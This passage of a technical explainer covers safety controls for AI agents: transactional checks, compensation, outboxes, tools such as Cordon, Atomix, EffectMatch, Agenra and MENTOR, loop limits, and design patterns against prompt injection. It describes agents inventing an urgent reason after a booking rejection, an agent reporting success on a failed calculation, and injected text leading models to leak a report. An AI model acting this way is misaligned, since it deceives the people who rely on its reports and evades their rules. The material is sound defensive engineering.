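An approval can also lapse while the record stays the same. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 published security advisories for three agent products. In 12, the approval didn't cover the action that ran. In the other five, the approval remained in force after something it depended on changed, such as the script a user had approved.

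Checking separately for an active approval and a matching version can let an unapproved change through. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and the manager approves the change again, then withdraws the second approval. The first approval is still active and the second names the current version, so both checks can pass even though no active approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro's system requires a single approval to meet every condition at the moment of the write. If a different service holds the approvals, that service can issue a reservation that expires, works once and covers only the approved change.

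In one set of tests, coding agents fixed a bug and then tried to publish the fix after their approval to do so had lapsed. A server that checked only the files published all 12 fixes, while one that also checked the approval published none. After 11 of the 12 refusals, the agents published to a test site instead, which their instructions gave as an alternative and which had its own approval. The added checks took less than a millisecond on average.

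### The shop's refund in code

The shop can make three checks and the ledger entry in one database transaction:

```
refund(customer, order_id, amount):
    begin transaction
    order = read order_id and lock it until the transaction ends
    new_total = order.refunded + amount
    reason = none

    if order.customer != customer:
        reason = "order belongs to someone else"
    else if amount <= 0:
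        reason = "amount must be above zero"
    else if new_total > order.paid:
        reason = "refunds would exceed the payment"

    if reason is none:
        order.refunded = new_total
        order.status = "refund issued"
        add the payment to the outgoing queue

    add order_id, amount and reason to the log
    commit transaction
```

The harness supplies `customer` from the login because a model could copy a false name from a message. The second check prevents negative refunds, which would reduce the recorded total and allow a larger payment later.

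For order 4417, the ledger shows £40 paid and £15 refunded. The agent proposes a £40 refund for the cracked kettle. The first two checks pass, but `new_total` is £55, so the code rejects the proposal and saves only the log entry. The harness returns the reason to the agent, which reads the ledger again and proposes £25. Now `new_total` is £40, all three checks pass, and the code commits the new total, the order's status, the queued payment and the log entry together.

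The lock prevents the race with the member of staff. If both refunds go through this function, the second waits for the first to finish and then reads the updated total. The bank isn't part of the database transaction, so the payment stays in the queue until after the commit.

The three checks don't prevent duplicate refunds. If the harness loses the reply to a £10 refund and sends the request again, the shop could pay twice, since two £10 refunds fit within the remaining £25. The developers can prevent this by giving each proposal a number and adding a fourth check that rejects any proposal whose number is already in the ledger.

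## Holding back and undoing the effects of a transaction

The shop's refund function holds each payment in a queue until the database transaction commits. If the function paid first and the transaction then failed, a rollback would restore the ledger, but the customer would still have the money. Agents run into this problem whenever a task has effects outside the operator's own systems.

### What a snapshot cannot restore

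A snapshot is a saved copy of some state, such as the contents of a database or folder, that software can restore later. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring a state exactly. The earlier state must be fully recorded. Whoever undoes the change must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A refund fails the second condition once the money has gone out, and an email fails the third once the customer has received it.

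Waghmare and Sufi also labeled 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol. Of the 203 tools whose effects might need undoing, they labeled 115 (57%) as irreversible. These labels are drafts made with help from AI. When one of the two reviewed 148 of them, again with AI suggestions, only 75 matched the draft, and most of the others were rated harder to undo.

Restoring a snapshot can also erase later changes worth keeping. If a shop restored last night's database to undo one bad refund, it would lose today's orders. In one test, an agent edited a file and another writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the snapshot removed both edits. Comparing and merging the versions kept the later edit, but this method couldn't resolve overlapping edits.

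*Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point, but can only partly reverse the agent's changes to the outside world. Restoring only the context is risky, because an agent with no record of having sent an email may send it again. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) reports that rollback is the rarest capability among the systems it covers, and that rollback of outside effects such as payments is even rarer.

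### Copying, holding and compensating

Designers have three ways to handle a change they may want to cancel. They can make it on a copy and replace the original only at the commit, which works for files and databases the operator controls. They can hold it in an outbox, a list of actions that the software sends only after the commit. Or they can let it happen and, if a later step fails, run a compensating action that makes up for it, such as canceling a booking.

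A sequence of steps with a compensating action for each is called a saga, a pattern that database researchers introduced in 1987. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, adapted it to language-model agents a year before their work on Mnemosyne. Each operation Tᵢ has a compensating operation Cᵢ. If Tⱼ fails, the software runs

Cⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₂, …, C₁,

starting with the most recent. In their example, an agent books a flight to Berlin, a Berlin hotel and then a train to Cologne. If the train booking fails, the software cancels the hotel first and the flight second. It tracks which bookings depend on which, so that it can cancel and replan only the affected part of the trip.

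The traveler may still have to pay cancellation fees, so the result is acceptable but not identical to the original state. Other people can also see and act on the bookings before the software cancels them. Chang and Geng's March 2025 experiments tested whether models could reschedule events after a disruption, so they give little evidence about how reliably the system reverses bookings with real companies.

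Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, criticize SagaLLM for relying on a language model to find each compensating operation and its inputs. A model could choose the wrong tool to cancel a booking, or give the tool the wrong reference number. Their system logs every tool call and works backward through the log after a failure. It takes each compensating tool from the original tool's definition or from the developer, and asks a model only if neither supplies one.

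If the software still finds no compensating tool, it assumes the original call had no side effects. Perera and colleagues, most of whom work for the software company WSO2, call this a simplification that may need more work. The assumption is false for an email tool, which has no inverse, so the software would skip the effect that a person most needs to know about. Waghmare and Sufi's default is safer because it treats any unrecognized tool as irreversible.

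### A refund whose stock update fails

Suppose the agent handles the cracked kettle in order 4417 with three effects: a £25 refund, an update that writes the kettle off in the warehouse's stock system, and an email telling the customer that her money is on its way. The harness runs them in that order, but stops when the stock system rejects the update.

| Treatment | Payment | Refund ledger | Email |
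|---|---|---|---|
| None | £25 paid | Shows £40 refunded in total | Not sent, unless the agent carries on |
| Copy of the shop's records only | £25 paid | Back to £15 | Not sent |
| Compensation | £25 paid, and the shop asks for it back | Shows £40 until the customer returns the money | Not sent |
| Copy and outbox | Nothing paid | Still £15 | Not sent |

The stock record stays the same in every row. The second row is the most dangerous, because discarding the copy also discards the only record of a real payment. The ledger would then show £25 still available, and the check on total refunds would let the agent pay it again.

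The order of the steps also matters. If the agent had sent the email first, compensation could only add a second email correcting it. With an outbox, the harness would delete the message before anyone saw it.

In the last row, no changes remain, but the customer doesn't get the money she is owed because a stock record failed to update. The harness can retry the update, or the developers can move it out of the transaction. A transaction should contain only changes that have to agree with each other, such as the payment, its ledger entry and an email that mentions it.

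### Cordon and the check on a whole task

An agent investigating a computer outage reads logs that happen to contain a secret key, summarizes them and posts the summary to a team chat. Each step looks reasonable, yet together they may disclose the key. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, built a system that postpones the decision until software can examine the whole task:

1. Cordon intercepts each tool call just before it runs and attaches it to the task's transaction.
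2. It applies changes to files in shadow state, a private copy that later steps of the same task read from. The real files stay as they were.
3. It puts messages, network requests and other outward actions in an outbox, with the recipient, the content and the permission each one needs.
4. It gives every result a label and records which later results, changes and messages came from it. The summary therefore remains linked to the log with the key, even if the key's exact text no longer appears.
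5. It checks the whole transaction against its rules. For example, nothing derived from a secret may go to an unauthorized recipient, and untrusted text may not justify a change to a sensitive file.
6. If the checks pass, it copies the shadow state over the real files and releases the outbox. Otherwise it discards both and keeps a record.

If the system crashes partway through sending a message, Cordon resends it only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise it leaves the case for a person.

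Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent's model. Without protection, the agent completed the harmful action in all 45. Existing kinds of defense stopped 14 before the commit, detected five afterward and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. In one workflow, a routine-looking helper command added a line to a file that controls remote logins. The command's text gave little sign of this change, but the altered file appeared in shadow state, where Cordon's rules caught it.

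The design of this comparison favors Cordon. Its developers wrote the workflows around the risks it addresses, and the rules it enforces also define what counts as a violation. The rival defenses were adapted versions. The 45 cases pair nine kinds of defense with five risks, so each case tested only one kind, and an operator who combined several might stop more than 14.

The table shows the overhead of the checks on the same workflows, including time spent waiting for approval. Tokens are the units of text a model processes.

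| Response to approval requests | Mean time per task | Requests | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Cordon | 25.6 s | 0 | 1.89 million |
| Approve all | 31.4 s | 45 | 1.36 million |
| Reject risky actions | 23.6 s | 36 | 1.42 million |
| Mixed | 31.1 s | 40 | 1.45 million |

Cordon used fewer tokens partly because it ended some harmful runs early, so it may not reduce token use as much in ordinary work. The approvals followed a fixed policy, and a busy person might take much longer to answer.

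Cordon made little difference to how often the agent completed harmless tasks. The agent completed 90.0% of a set of tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, with Cordon and 87.5% without it. It completed every task in a set from Terminal-Bench with or without Cordon.

In 15 trials with scripted failures, Cordon rolled back local changes in a median of 4 milliseconds, and the task could resume every time. Restoring files with git left a median of 73 differences, mostly because git doesn't restore files it isn't tracking. Adding a command that deletes such files let the task resume in 12 of 15 trials. The other three failed because git had not restored file permissions.

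Cordon covers only actions that pass through it and whose effects it can observe. A plugin that changes records on its own server is outside the shadow state, so Cordon has to block it or note that it can't undo the change.

### Atomix and the wait for earlier work

Suppose one of the shop's agents is canceling an order while another, which read the order a minute earlier, is changing its delivery address and preparing an email to confirm the change. If the email goes out before the cancellation is finished, the shop will have promised to deliver a canceled order. Checking the second agent's work alone wouldn't reveal the problem, because that work is consistent in itself. The software also has to check that all earlier work on the order is finished before it sends the email.

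*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives each transaction a number that fixes its place in the sequence. While the agent works, Atomix records every resource the transaction has read or might affect. When the agent's calls have finished, the surrounding software seals the transaction, and Atomix rejects any later addition. The list must be complete because Atomix can't check for conflicts over a resource it hasn't recorded.

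Each resource also has a frontier, a marker showing how far along the sequence all earlier work on it has finished. A transaction T with number e(T) can commit only when

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r on its list.

If the cancellation is number 7 and the address change is number 8, number 8 waits until 7 commits or aborts. Transactions on other orders continue. If the cancellation commits, the order gets a new version number, so Atomix aborts the address change without sending the email and has the agent start again from the current record. This version check is strict, and in tests by Zheng and colleagues, a similar rule blocked many writes after harmless changes.

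Atomix holds only some effects. It runs a refundable booking immediately, because the agent may need the confirmation, and cancels it if the transaction aborts. It delays changes that can wait, such as writing a local file, and holds emails, transfers and other irreversible actions until the commit. The agent receives only a notice that a held action is queued, so it shouldn't tell a customer that her refund has gone through.

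To test the outbox, Mohammadi and colleagues created 500 cases in which a failed tool, an outdated record, a timeout or a similar problem meant that an email should not be sent.

| Method | Invalid emails sent |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and retrying | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email wrongly classified | 300 |

Every method also delivered all 500 valid emails. Compensation did badly because it acts only after the email has been sent. Two older methods that hold effects back also sent no invalid emails, though they needed about 50 and 30 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. The evidence is therefore stronger for holding back irreversible effects than for Atomix in particular.

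A second test made 30% of tool calls fail while GPT-4.1 worked on simulated retail tasks. Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks without leaving stray effects, and restoring a checkpoint finished 16, effectively a tie. The six other methods finished between zero and two. In a third test, four simulated agents made conflicting changes to the same orders. Without protection, they broke a rule about five times per run, while Atomix had no violations in 100 runs. Locking each agent's entire workflow was just as safe, but agents waited an average of 112 milliseconds, and 45 milliseconds even when working on different orders.

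Atomix's bookkeeping took 7.7 microseconds per step, far less than a typical tool call takes. That figure excludes the time an email spends waiting for earlier transactions. One stuck agent can hold up everything that touches the same order until a timeout removes the agent.

The larger burden is describing every tool correctly. When the researchers made a tool's list of affected resources too narrow, 66 of 200 trials broke a rule. When they mislabeled the kind of effect a tool has, Atomix released 17 irreversible actions in 200 trials. Atomix also doesn't check whether a change makes sense. In one test, it committed all 22 invalid changes until the researchers added a separate check, like the shop's check on total refunds. With that check in place, all 22 were stopped.

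### EffectMatch and the comparison with what someone approved

Even an approved call can do more than its description suggests. At the shop, for example, closing a complaint also emailed the customer.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EffectMatch, which compares the actual changes with the approved result. In the paper's example, an application approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The agent's database command makes that change, but an automatic rule in the database also adds a notification. EffectMatch runs the command in a transaction that it keeps open, collects both changes, finds that the notification wasn't approved and rolls back both. It also saves the decision so that a later program doesn't treat the invoice as paid.

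The result of a transaction is exact if the list of changes that occurred is complete and matches the approved changes, diverged if the list is complete but doesn't match, and indeterminate if the software can't establish that the list is complete. Later steps can continue only if the result is exact.

EffectMatch is demanding because it must observe or block every route by which the command could leave a lasting change, including automatic rules and functions inside the database. It must also attribute each change to this command and record enough detail to compare it, such as the new value as well as the table name. When Zhang and colleagues hid the extra change from EffectMatch, it accepted the wrong result in all 20 trials.

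They tested the comparison on 12 business tasks, such as canceling part of an order, and wrote the approved results before the runs. EffectMatch saved all 36 correct results and rejected all 117 incorrect ones. A simpler system that rolled back only when a tool reported an error accepted all 117 incorrect results. On three database tasks, they also tested a rule from AgentSpec, the enforcement software by Wang, Poskitt and Sun. The rule blocked unapproved writes that were visible in the command but none of the 27 faults that occurred inside the database.

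A larger test with 206 tasks also had no incorrect commits, but it took its approved results from earlier correct runs. The test therefore shows that the comparison works when someone supplies the right answer. In practice, the agent can't supply that answer, because it would be approving its own work. The shop can calculate the approved result of a refund from the order and the amount, but "improve the product descriptions" has no single correct result to compare against.

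Checking can also leave good work unsaved. In tests with live agents, all 54 runs with EffectMatch reached the correct result, but EffectMatch initially saved only 51. The other three succeeded after Zhang and colleagues corrected how the software ended a run and tried again. On local business tasks, the system added about a millisecond.

### Services that offer neither staging nor an undo

Many outside services act as soon as they receive a request and provide no way to undo the action. Sometimes the provider can fix this, as Railway did by adding a delay to deletions after PocketOS lost its data. Otherwise, the operator has to apply its controls before the agent sends the request.

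Zhang and colleagues recommend a gateway that holds the only credential for the service. The gateway builds the request from the approved change, so the agent can't add a field or choose another recipient. It also attaches an idempotency key, which prevents duplicates just as the shop's numbered proposals do. Afterward, it reads back the result. If the shop's payment company never replies, the harness should treat the refund as uncertain, keep the email in the outbox and look up the payment before trying again.

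Reading back the result can limit further damage, but it can't repair what has already happened. In one test of EffectMatch on GitHub, someone else's change to an issue's title made the result differ from the approved one. EffectMatch detected the difference in all 40 trials and stopped the next step, but the changed title remained.

Another option is to refuse the call. *POLAR* (2026) describes software that scores how reversible a call is before it runs. According to Waghmare and Sufi, the software rejects calls that score too low. A strict threshold would stop every refund and email the shop sends, so it suits actions the agent rarely needs. For other actions, the software can ask a person to approve each one.

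Holding effects back only partly solves the problem when a transaction contains two irreversible effects, because the software has to release them one after the other at the commit, and the second may fail. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no software outside the services can prevent this, because prevention would require both services to support a shared commit. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which effects were released.

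The shop can at least choose the safer order, in which the harness releases the refund first and sends the email only after the payment company confirms the payment. If the email then fails, the customer has her money and the harness can try the email again.

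## Iterative interactions with limits on steps and totals

The shop's refund function can check each payment the agent makes while working through the 120 complaints, but a loop needs further limits because the result of each step shapes the next, so nobody can list the agent's actions in advance. Steps that each pass their own check can also add up to an outcome nobody wanted.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of the first problem. A user asks an agent to book business class on a short flight, which the company's manual allows only for an urgent business need. The booking tool rejects the request with a message that such a need is required. That message showed agents what to claim, and those with no other guard often invented an urgent reason and tried again.

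### How small risks and small payments add up

Suppose each step has a 0.2% chance of causing an unwanted change, and the steps are independent. The chance of at least one unwanted change in n steps is

1 − (1 − 0.002)ⁿ,

which comes to about 18% after 100 steps and 63% after 500. To keep it below 10%, the run would have to end after 52 steps.

The steps in a real run are rarely independent. An agent that misreads the returns policy may repeat the mistake on every complaint, so some runs contain many errors and others contain none. The chance of an error-free run is then higher than the formula gives, but the average is still 500 × 0.002 = 1 unwanted change per run.

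Payments can add up even without errors, so the backlog run has a £1,000 ceiling as well as a limit on each refund. With a limit of only €100 per step, a hotel's agent could still refund €5,000 over 50 steps. Halving the limit per step doesn't reduce this total if the agent can take twice as many steps.

### Six limits on a loop

The table shows how the shop could limit its backlog run.

| Limit | The shop's version | Failure it prevents |
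|---|---|---|
| Scope | Only the 120 listed complaints and their orders | The agent changes records that have nothing to do with the job |
| Number of steps | 15 tool calls per complaint | The agent repeats itself or never finishes |
| Cumulative total | £1,000 in refunds across the run | Small permitted payments add up to a large loss |
| Required order | Read the order before refunding it, and reply only after the payment company confirms the refund | The agent acts on missing information or promises money that hasn't gone out |
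| Stopping condition | The run ends when every complaint is closed or waiting for a person | The agent carries on after finishing the work, or stops too early |
| Checkpoint | Save progress after each complaint, and have a person read the first ten results | A restart repeats finished work, or one misunderstanding affects all 120 customers |

The designer also has to decide what counts toward a limit. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) counts effects instead of calls, so an email to two recipients uses two sends. Its software deducts each attempt from the allowance before the tool runs, and doesn't restore it if the tool fails, since the outcome may be unknown. That is the safer choice for emails and payments, but a few network errors could use up the allowance before the agent has done anything useful. Dyad, an open-source tool for building apps with AI, instead returns a user's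 quota when a message fails.

### Moving loop control from the prompt into code

In *Designing Agentic AI Systems for Subsurface Workflows*, Ajibade describes building an agent to interpret well logs (measurements of the rock along a borehole) with several of these limits set only in a prompt. Ajibade instructed the agent to work efficiently, avoid repeating calculations and follow the intended workflow. Small changes in the prompt's wording caused large changes in the agent's behavior, and the agent sometimes kept calculating after it had finished the task, despite explicit instructions to stop or summarize.

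The agent also repeated finished work. When a user asked for the average volume of shale (a fine-grained rock), it reloaded the data file and recalculated values it had computed 30 seconds earlier. In other cases it did steps in the wrong order. It tried to calculate how much water the rock holds before it had the rock's porosity (the share that is empty space), which the calculation requires. The calculation returned "not a number", but the agent reported success.

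Ajibade moved these decisions into code. The agent could still recommend a calculation, but the software ran it only if the inputs existed and had passed validation, and if the result did not already exist. The software then stored the result and locked it for later steps. Another check determined whether the workflow had reached a valid stopping point. The prompt still guided the style of interpretation.

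Ajibade reports that the agent became more predictable and efficient but gives no measurements, so this is one practitioner's experience. It is still a useful example because none of the new checks needs a language model. Ordinary code can check whether a porosity value exists, for instance.

### Agenra and permissions that run out

With limits on totals, unlike with fixed permissions, an action early in the loop can use up a permission that the agent needs later. Agenra is a language for writing permissions with such limits, together with software that enforces them. The software reads the list of permissions from the top and counts each call against the first one that covers it and has uses left.

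Suppose an agent has to delete two files, A and B. The table shows what happens under three lists of permissions, each of which works once.

| Permissions, in order | Delete A, then B | Delete A twice |
|---|---|---|
| B; A | Allowed | Blocked |
| A or B; A | Blocked at B | Allowed |
| B; A; A | Allowed | Allowed |

In the second row, someone has widened the first permission to cover A as well. Deleting A now uses up that permission, which leaves none for deleting B. The change was meant to loosen the limits, but it blocks a legitimate task and also allows a second deletion of A.

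Better bookkeeping can't always prevent this. Suppose one permission lets the agent delete either A or B, and another lets it delete either A or C. When the agent deletes A, the software has to count the deletion against one of the permissions, and the agent can then no longer delete the other file that permission covered. The right choice depends on which file the agent will need to delete next, which the software can't predict.

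Shivakumar and colleagues therefore check changes to a policy before anyone installs them. If Adm(P) is the set of call sequences that policy P allows, a new policy P′ preserves every existing workflow when

Adm(P) ⊆ Adm(P′).

To establish this for sequences of any length, the software pairs the usage counters of the old and new policies. It then checks that whenever the old policy has enough quota left to allow a call, the new one does too, and that the counters after the call form another acceptable pair. By induction, every workflow that ran under the old policy still runs. Raising a quota or adding a permission at the end of the list always passes.

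Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs, verifies this argument for the code that makes the decisions at run time. The proofs cover failed calls, approvals and information the agent discovers along the way. They assume that the software handles one call at a time, that outside services return the same results under both policies, and that unverified Python code passes each call on correctly.

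A policy that preserves every workflow can still be unsafe. In one example, an agent is allowed to send the public part of a report to Alice once. Raising the limit to two preserves every workflow but also lets the agent send the report again if a reviewer approves the second email. The designer has to check separately whether the policy allows outcomes it should forbid.

Ordinary tests can miss both problems. Shivakumar and colleagues tried the widened deletion policy on six workflows. It covered every individual request and passed a test that deleted B before A, but it broke the two workflows that deleted A first. Across 51 policy changes, their checks certified all 21 that preserved the workflows and none of the 30 that didn't. They wrote these changes themselves, so the result doesn't show how well the checks would work on a typical company's edits. They also certified a real change,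 in which Dyad raised a free quota from five messages to ten, though their model left out Dyad's returned quota and timed resets.

Certifying a change took about a tenth of a second. Searching for forbidden outcomes is much harder because the number of possible sequences grows quickly with their length. With six tools, the search visited about 67,000 states to cover sequences of up to six events. Covering up to eight events took 12.3 million states and more than two and a half minutes, so searching a 500-step loop this way is infeasible.

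The trials with live agents provide less evidence about Agenra. Hostile text led an unguarded Qwen model to send the private report in 15 of 20 runs and a Hermes model in 1 of 20. Agenra reduced both to zero, but so did a simple guard that the researchers wrote by hand. Blocking the harmful email didn't help the agents send the right one. Under attack, Qwen completed only 5 of 20 tasks and Hermes 10, with or without a guard.

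### MENTOR and guards that suggest the next step

An agent that only receives refusals may never finish its task. In the tests by Anand and colleagues, the rule-based guard AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting an alternative, and in five of those runs the agent booked nothing. DynaGuard, a guard that uses a language model as a judge, once blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because it misread the manual.

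MENTOR also blocks calls, but it tells the agent what it could do instead. A language model first translates a written manual into formal rules, such as these for booking a trip:

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Don't book before checking the distance | ¬book W check |
| Don't fly if the distance is under 500 km | G(short → G ¬fly) |
| Book the trip before finishing | F booked |

Here W means "until, if ever", G means "from now on" and F means "at some point before the end". The software uses these rules to block any call that would make it impossible to finish the task correctly, and to suggest one that would bring the agent closer to finishing. A separate solver checks the details of each call. For example, if the agent asks for business class without a valid reason, the solver suggests economy.

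The software can deliver this advice as text in the tool's reply. If it has access to the model's word-by-word probabilities, it can also set the probability of a forbidden tool name to zero as the model writes. The software blocks the agent from ending the task while a duty remains open. On MANTRA, a benchmark based on written manuals, this block applied only during the first 25 calls, and every run ended after 40 calls.

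The table shows the average share of successful runs on MANTRA for two small open models that received advice as text and two commercial models without MENTOR.

| Domain | Qwen3 8B: alone | With MENTOR | Llama 3.1 8B: alone | With MENTOR | GPT-5.4 mini: alone | Claude Haiku 4.5: alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 80% | 26% | 61% | 72% | 76% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 48% | 78% | 48% | 59% | 71% | 71% |
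| Retail | 31% | 53% | 12% | 39% | 39% | 29% |
| Airline | 46% | 75% | 24% | 60% | 47% | 67% |

With MENTOR, Qwen3 outperformed both unguarded commercial models in all four domains. Llama improved a great deal but still trailed both in two domains. These commercial models are the cheaper ones in their families, so the results don't show that a small model with MENTOR can match the strongest models. On a second benchmark, AgentOrca, the share of banking tasks that Llama completed in all five attempts rose from 0% to 76%.

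MENTOR's advantage over other guards was less consistent with a larger model. With Qwen3.6 27B, AgentSpec succeeded in 84% of runs in the Operations domain, compared with 79% for MENTOR. Some of the paper's baseline figures are also inconsistent. Unguarded Qwen3 passed all five attempts on 45% of Operations tasks in one table and 28% in another.

MENTOR's rules are fixed during a run, but some of the facts they depend on come from a language model, which the researchers call a labeler. It reads the user's request and any tool results written in ordinary prose, and converts them into values the rules can use. With GPT-4.1 as the labeler, Qwen3 passed all three attempts on 80% of Sneaky Sasquatch tasks. With any of five open models as the labeler, it did so on only 2–7%, far worse than with no guard, so strict rules can do harm when the facts they depend on are wrong. A small model the researchers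 trained for labeling reached 68%.

Translating the manual carries a similar risk. Anand and colleagues test the translation on example runs but acknowledge that this can't prove the translation captures every requirement. When a weaker model wrote the rules, Qwen3's score in the Operations domain fell from 64% to 34%. A designer should have someone who knows the manual review the rules before the agent uses them.

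### Choosing a workflow instead of each step

A designer can also remove most of the agent's choices from the loop. In *GraphFlow* (Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi, 2026), people approve workflows drawn as diagrams. The agent picks one, fills in details such as which records to process, and launches it. Ordinary software then runs the steps and calls a model only if the diagram includes a step for one.

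Morris and colleagues want to stop small errors from adding up over a long task. A fixed diagram prevents an agent from choosing the wrong next step and lets a person review the order of steps before the run, but it doesn't make an unreliable service reliable.

The evidence so far comes from an early version that three clinics used in 2025. Of 8,728 runs, one per patient, 97.08% completed. That figure covers only the call that created an order in the clinic's health record system, not the other steps in the patient's care. Success ranged from 88.9% at one clinic to 100% at another, and most failures came from outside systems, for example when a doctor lacked permission to place orders in a department. The pilot didn't compare fixed diagrams with an agent that chose its own steps.

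The pilot also didn't test GraphFlow's planned proofs, because they were still in development. GraphFlow is designed to prove correctness only for workflows without loops. It can still run workflows with loops, but it checks them during execution instead of proving them correct beforehand.

The shop could handle ordinary complaints with a fixed workflow that reads the complaint and the order, asks the agent for a refund amount and a reply, checks the amount, pays it, sends the reply and closes the case. But a complaint about two orders might not fit, so the workflow would need a way to pass such cases to a person.

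### LoopSkill and the trade-off between safety and liveness

Safety means nothing forbidden happens, and liveness means legitimate work eventually finishes. A system that rejects everything is safe but has no liveness. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a strict controller for coding agents in *LoopSkill* and found that it came close to this extreme.

In LoopSkill, one agent writes a fix and another reviews it. Only a component called the State Gateway can record progress. It accepts a report only if the report matches the current task, the current version of the records and the exact files the agent produced. This prevents a review of an old version from counting as approval of a new one.

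Zhao and colleagues compared three arrangements on 20 real software bugs, with 30 minutes for each attempt. They used hidden tests to determine whether each fix worked. The totals below leave out two runs that had no valid result.

| Arrangement | Correct fixes | Workflows completed under LoopSkill's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding agent | 14 of 20 | Not applicable |
| Coding agent and reviewer | 11 of 19 | Not applicable |
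| LoopSkill | 7 of 19 | 0 of 19 |

LoopSkill never completed its own procedure, even in the seven cases where the agent had fixed the bug. Eight of the 19 workflows failed because of mismatches or errors in the reports, and six because of problems with setting up or identifying the task. Three got stuck trying to recover a lost message, and two broke other rules.

Many of these failures came from clerical work that the system gave to the models. For example, a report had to contain the right digest, a code calculated from the contents of a file, and choosing the wrong one from several could block a good fix. Zhao and colleagues recommend having software calculate the digests, fill in the version numbers and handle lost messages, while keeping the identity checks just as strict. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, having the harness keep the version number prevented unsafe writes, which supports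 this advice.

The comparison is weak evidence that LoopSkill makes agents worse at fixing bugs. Zhao and colleagues cut the study from a planned 140 runs to 60 after seeing some results. Among the 18 bugs with valid results for both LoopSkill and the agent with a reviewer, LoopSkill did worse on four and better on none, which could be chance. The 30-minute limit also puts a system designed for longer projects at a disadvantage. But 19 failures out of 19 leave little doubt that this version was unusable in that setting.

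Zhao and colleagues didn't measure how often the gateway accepted something it should have rejected, so the study doesn't show how much the strictness improved safety either. A designer running a similar test should count wrongful acceptances, wrongful rejections and finished tasks separately.

### The shop's backlog run

The shop can avoid this kind of deadlock by giving every complaint a way out of the loop. In this version, the harness chooses the next complaint, and the agent decides how to handle it:

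```
for each of the 120 listed complaints:
    if it is closed or waiting for a person: skip it

    let the agent make up to 15 tool calls:
        read:    this complaint and its order only
        refund:  once, after reading the order, up to £50,
                 if the run's total stays within £1,000
        reply:   once, after any refund is confirmed
        close:   only after replying

    if the complaint is still open: pass it to a person
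    save progress

    if this was the tenth complaint: wait for a person's review
    if the last five all went to a person: stop the run
```

The agent can make at most 120 × 15 = 1,800 tool calls. If it gets stuck on a complaint, the harness passes that complaint to a person and moves on. The last rule stops the run when there is a wider problem, such as an outage at the payment company.

The harness has to store the running total in the refund ledger and add each refund to it before paying. If it kept the total only in memory, a crash would reset it to zero, and the restarted run could pay out another £1,000.

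The agent can also reach the ceiling while customers are still owed money. If 30 customers are each owed £50, the first 20 refunds use up the £1,000, so a customer's place in the list determines whether she gets paid. The harness should pass the other ten complaints to a person before the agent replies to them. Otherwise, the agent might take the rejected refund as a decision on the complaint and tell the customer that she isn't owed anything.

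## Fixing the plan before the agent reads untrusted text

Prompt injection can make an agent misuse an action it is allowed to take. Suppose one of the shop's 120 complaints is about an intact £50 pan and contains hidden instructions to refund the full price. If the agent follows them, it uses a permitted tool on an order within its scope, for an amount within every limit. The ledger check also passes, because the customer did pay £50. A proxy that removes forbidden tools can't prevent this refund.

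A list of tools determines which operations an agent can perform, but hostile text can still influence which ones it uses and with what arguments. For example, hostile text could cause an assistant that can only find and move files to move private ones to a shared drive.

Training a model to distinguish the shop's instructions from the text of a complaint reduces the risk without eliminating it. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue that general-purpose agents built on current language models are therefore unlikely to offer reliable protection. They propose instead that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. Their six design patterns apply this rule to different degrees, and each makes the agent somewhat less flexible.

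### Six patterns that limit the influence of hostile text

In the action-selector pattern, the model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never reads the result. If a customer asks where her parcel is, the model picks "show tracking" and the software displays the courier's status directly.

Plan-then-execute lets the agent do more. The model lists all its tool calls before it reads any untrusted text, then carries them out. The results can fill in details of later calls but can't add new calls.

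Map-reduce gives each document to a separate model that has no tools. Each model returns a short answer that software can check. For example, when collecting a month's invoices, each model answers yes or no to whether its file is an invoice from that month, and a later step emails the files marked yes. Malicious instructions in a file can cause the model to mark it as an invoice, but an attacker could achieve the same with a fake invoice.

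The dual-model pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, uses a planning model with tools and an isolated model without any. The isolated model reads untrusted text and stores its answer under a name such as `$ADDRESS`. The planning model can pass `$ADDRESS` to an email tool without seeing the value, which ordinary software fills in when the call runs. In the code-then-execute pattern, the planning model writes a whole program that calls tools and isolated models.

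Context minimization deals with hostile text in the user's own request. Someone might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add text meant to produce a huge discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and the harness deletes the request before the model writes its reply.

| Pattern | What the model choosing actions can read | What hostile text can still affect | What the agent loses | Closest interaction type |
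|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The request | Nothing, if the text is in the data | Requests outside the list, and any follow-up on results | Read-only or transactional |
| Plan-then-execute | The request, then results once the plan is fixed | The content of planned steps | Steps that depend on what it reads | Transactional |
| Map-reduce | The request and a short answer about each document | The answer about its own document | Tasks that compare documents in full | Iterative |
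| Dual model | The request and the names of stored values | The stored values | Decisions that depend on the text itself | Read-only or transactional |
| Code-then-execute | The request | The stored values, and which branch of the program runs | Steps the program didn't anticipate | Transactional or iterative |
| Context minimization | The request, then results without the request | Which query runs | Replies that depend on the user's wording | Read-only |

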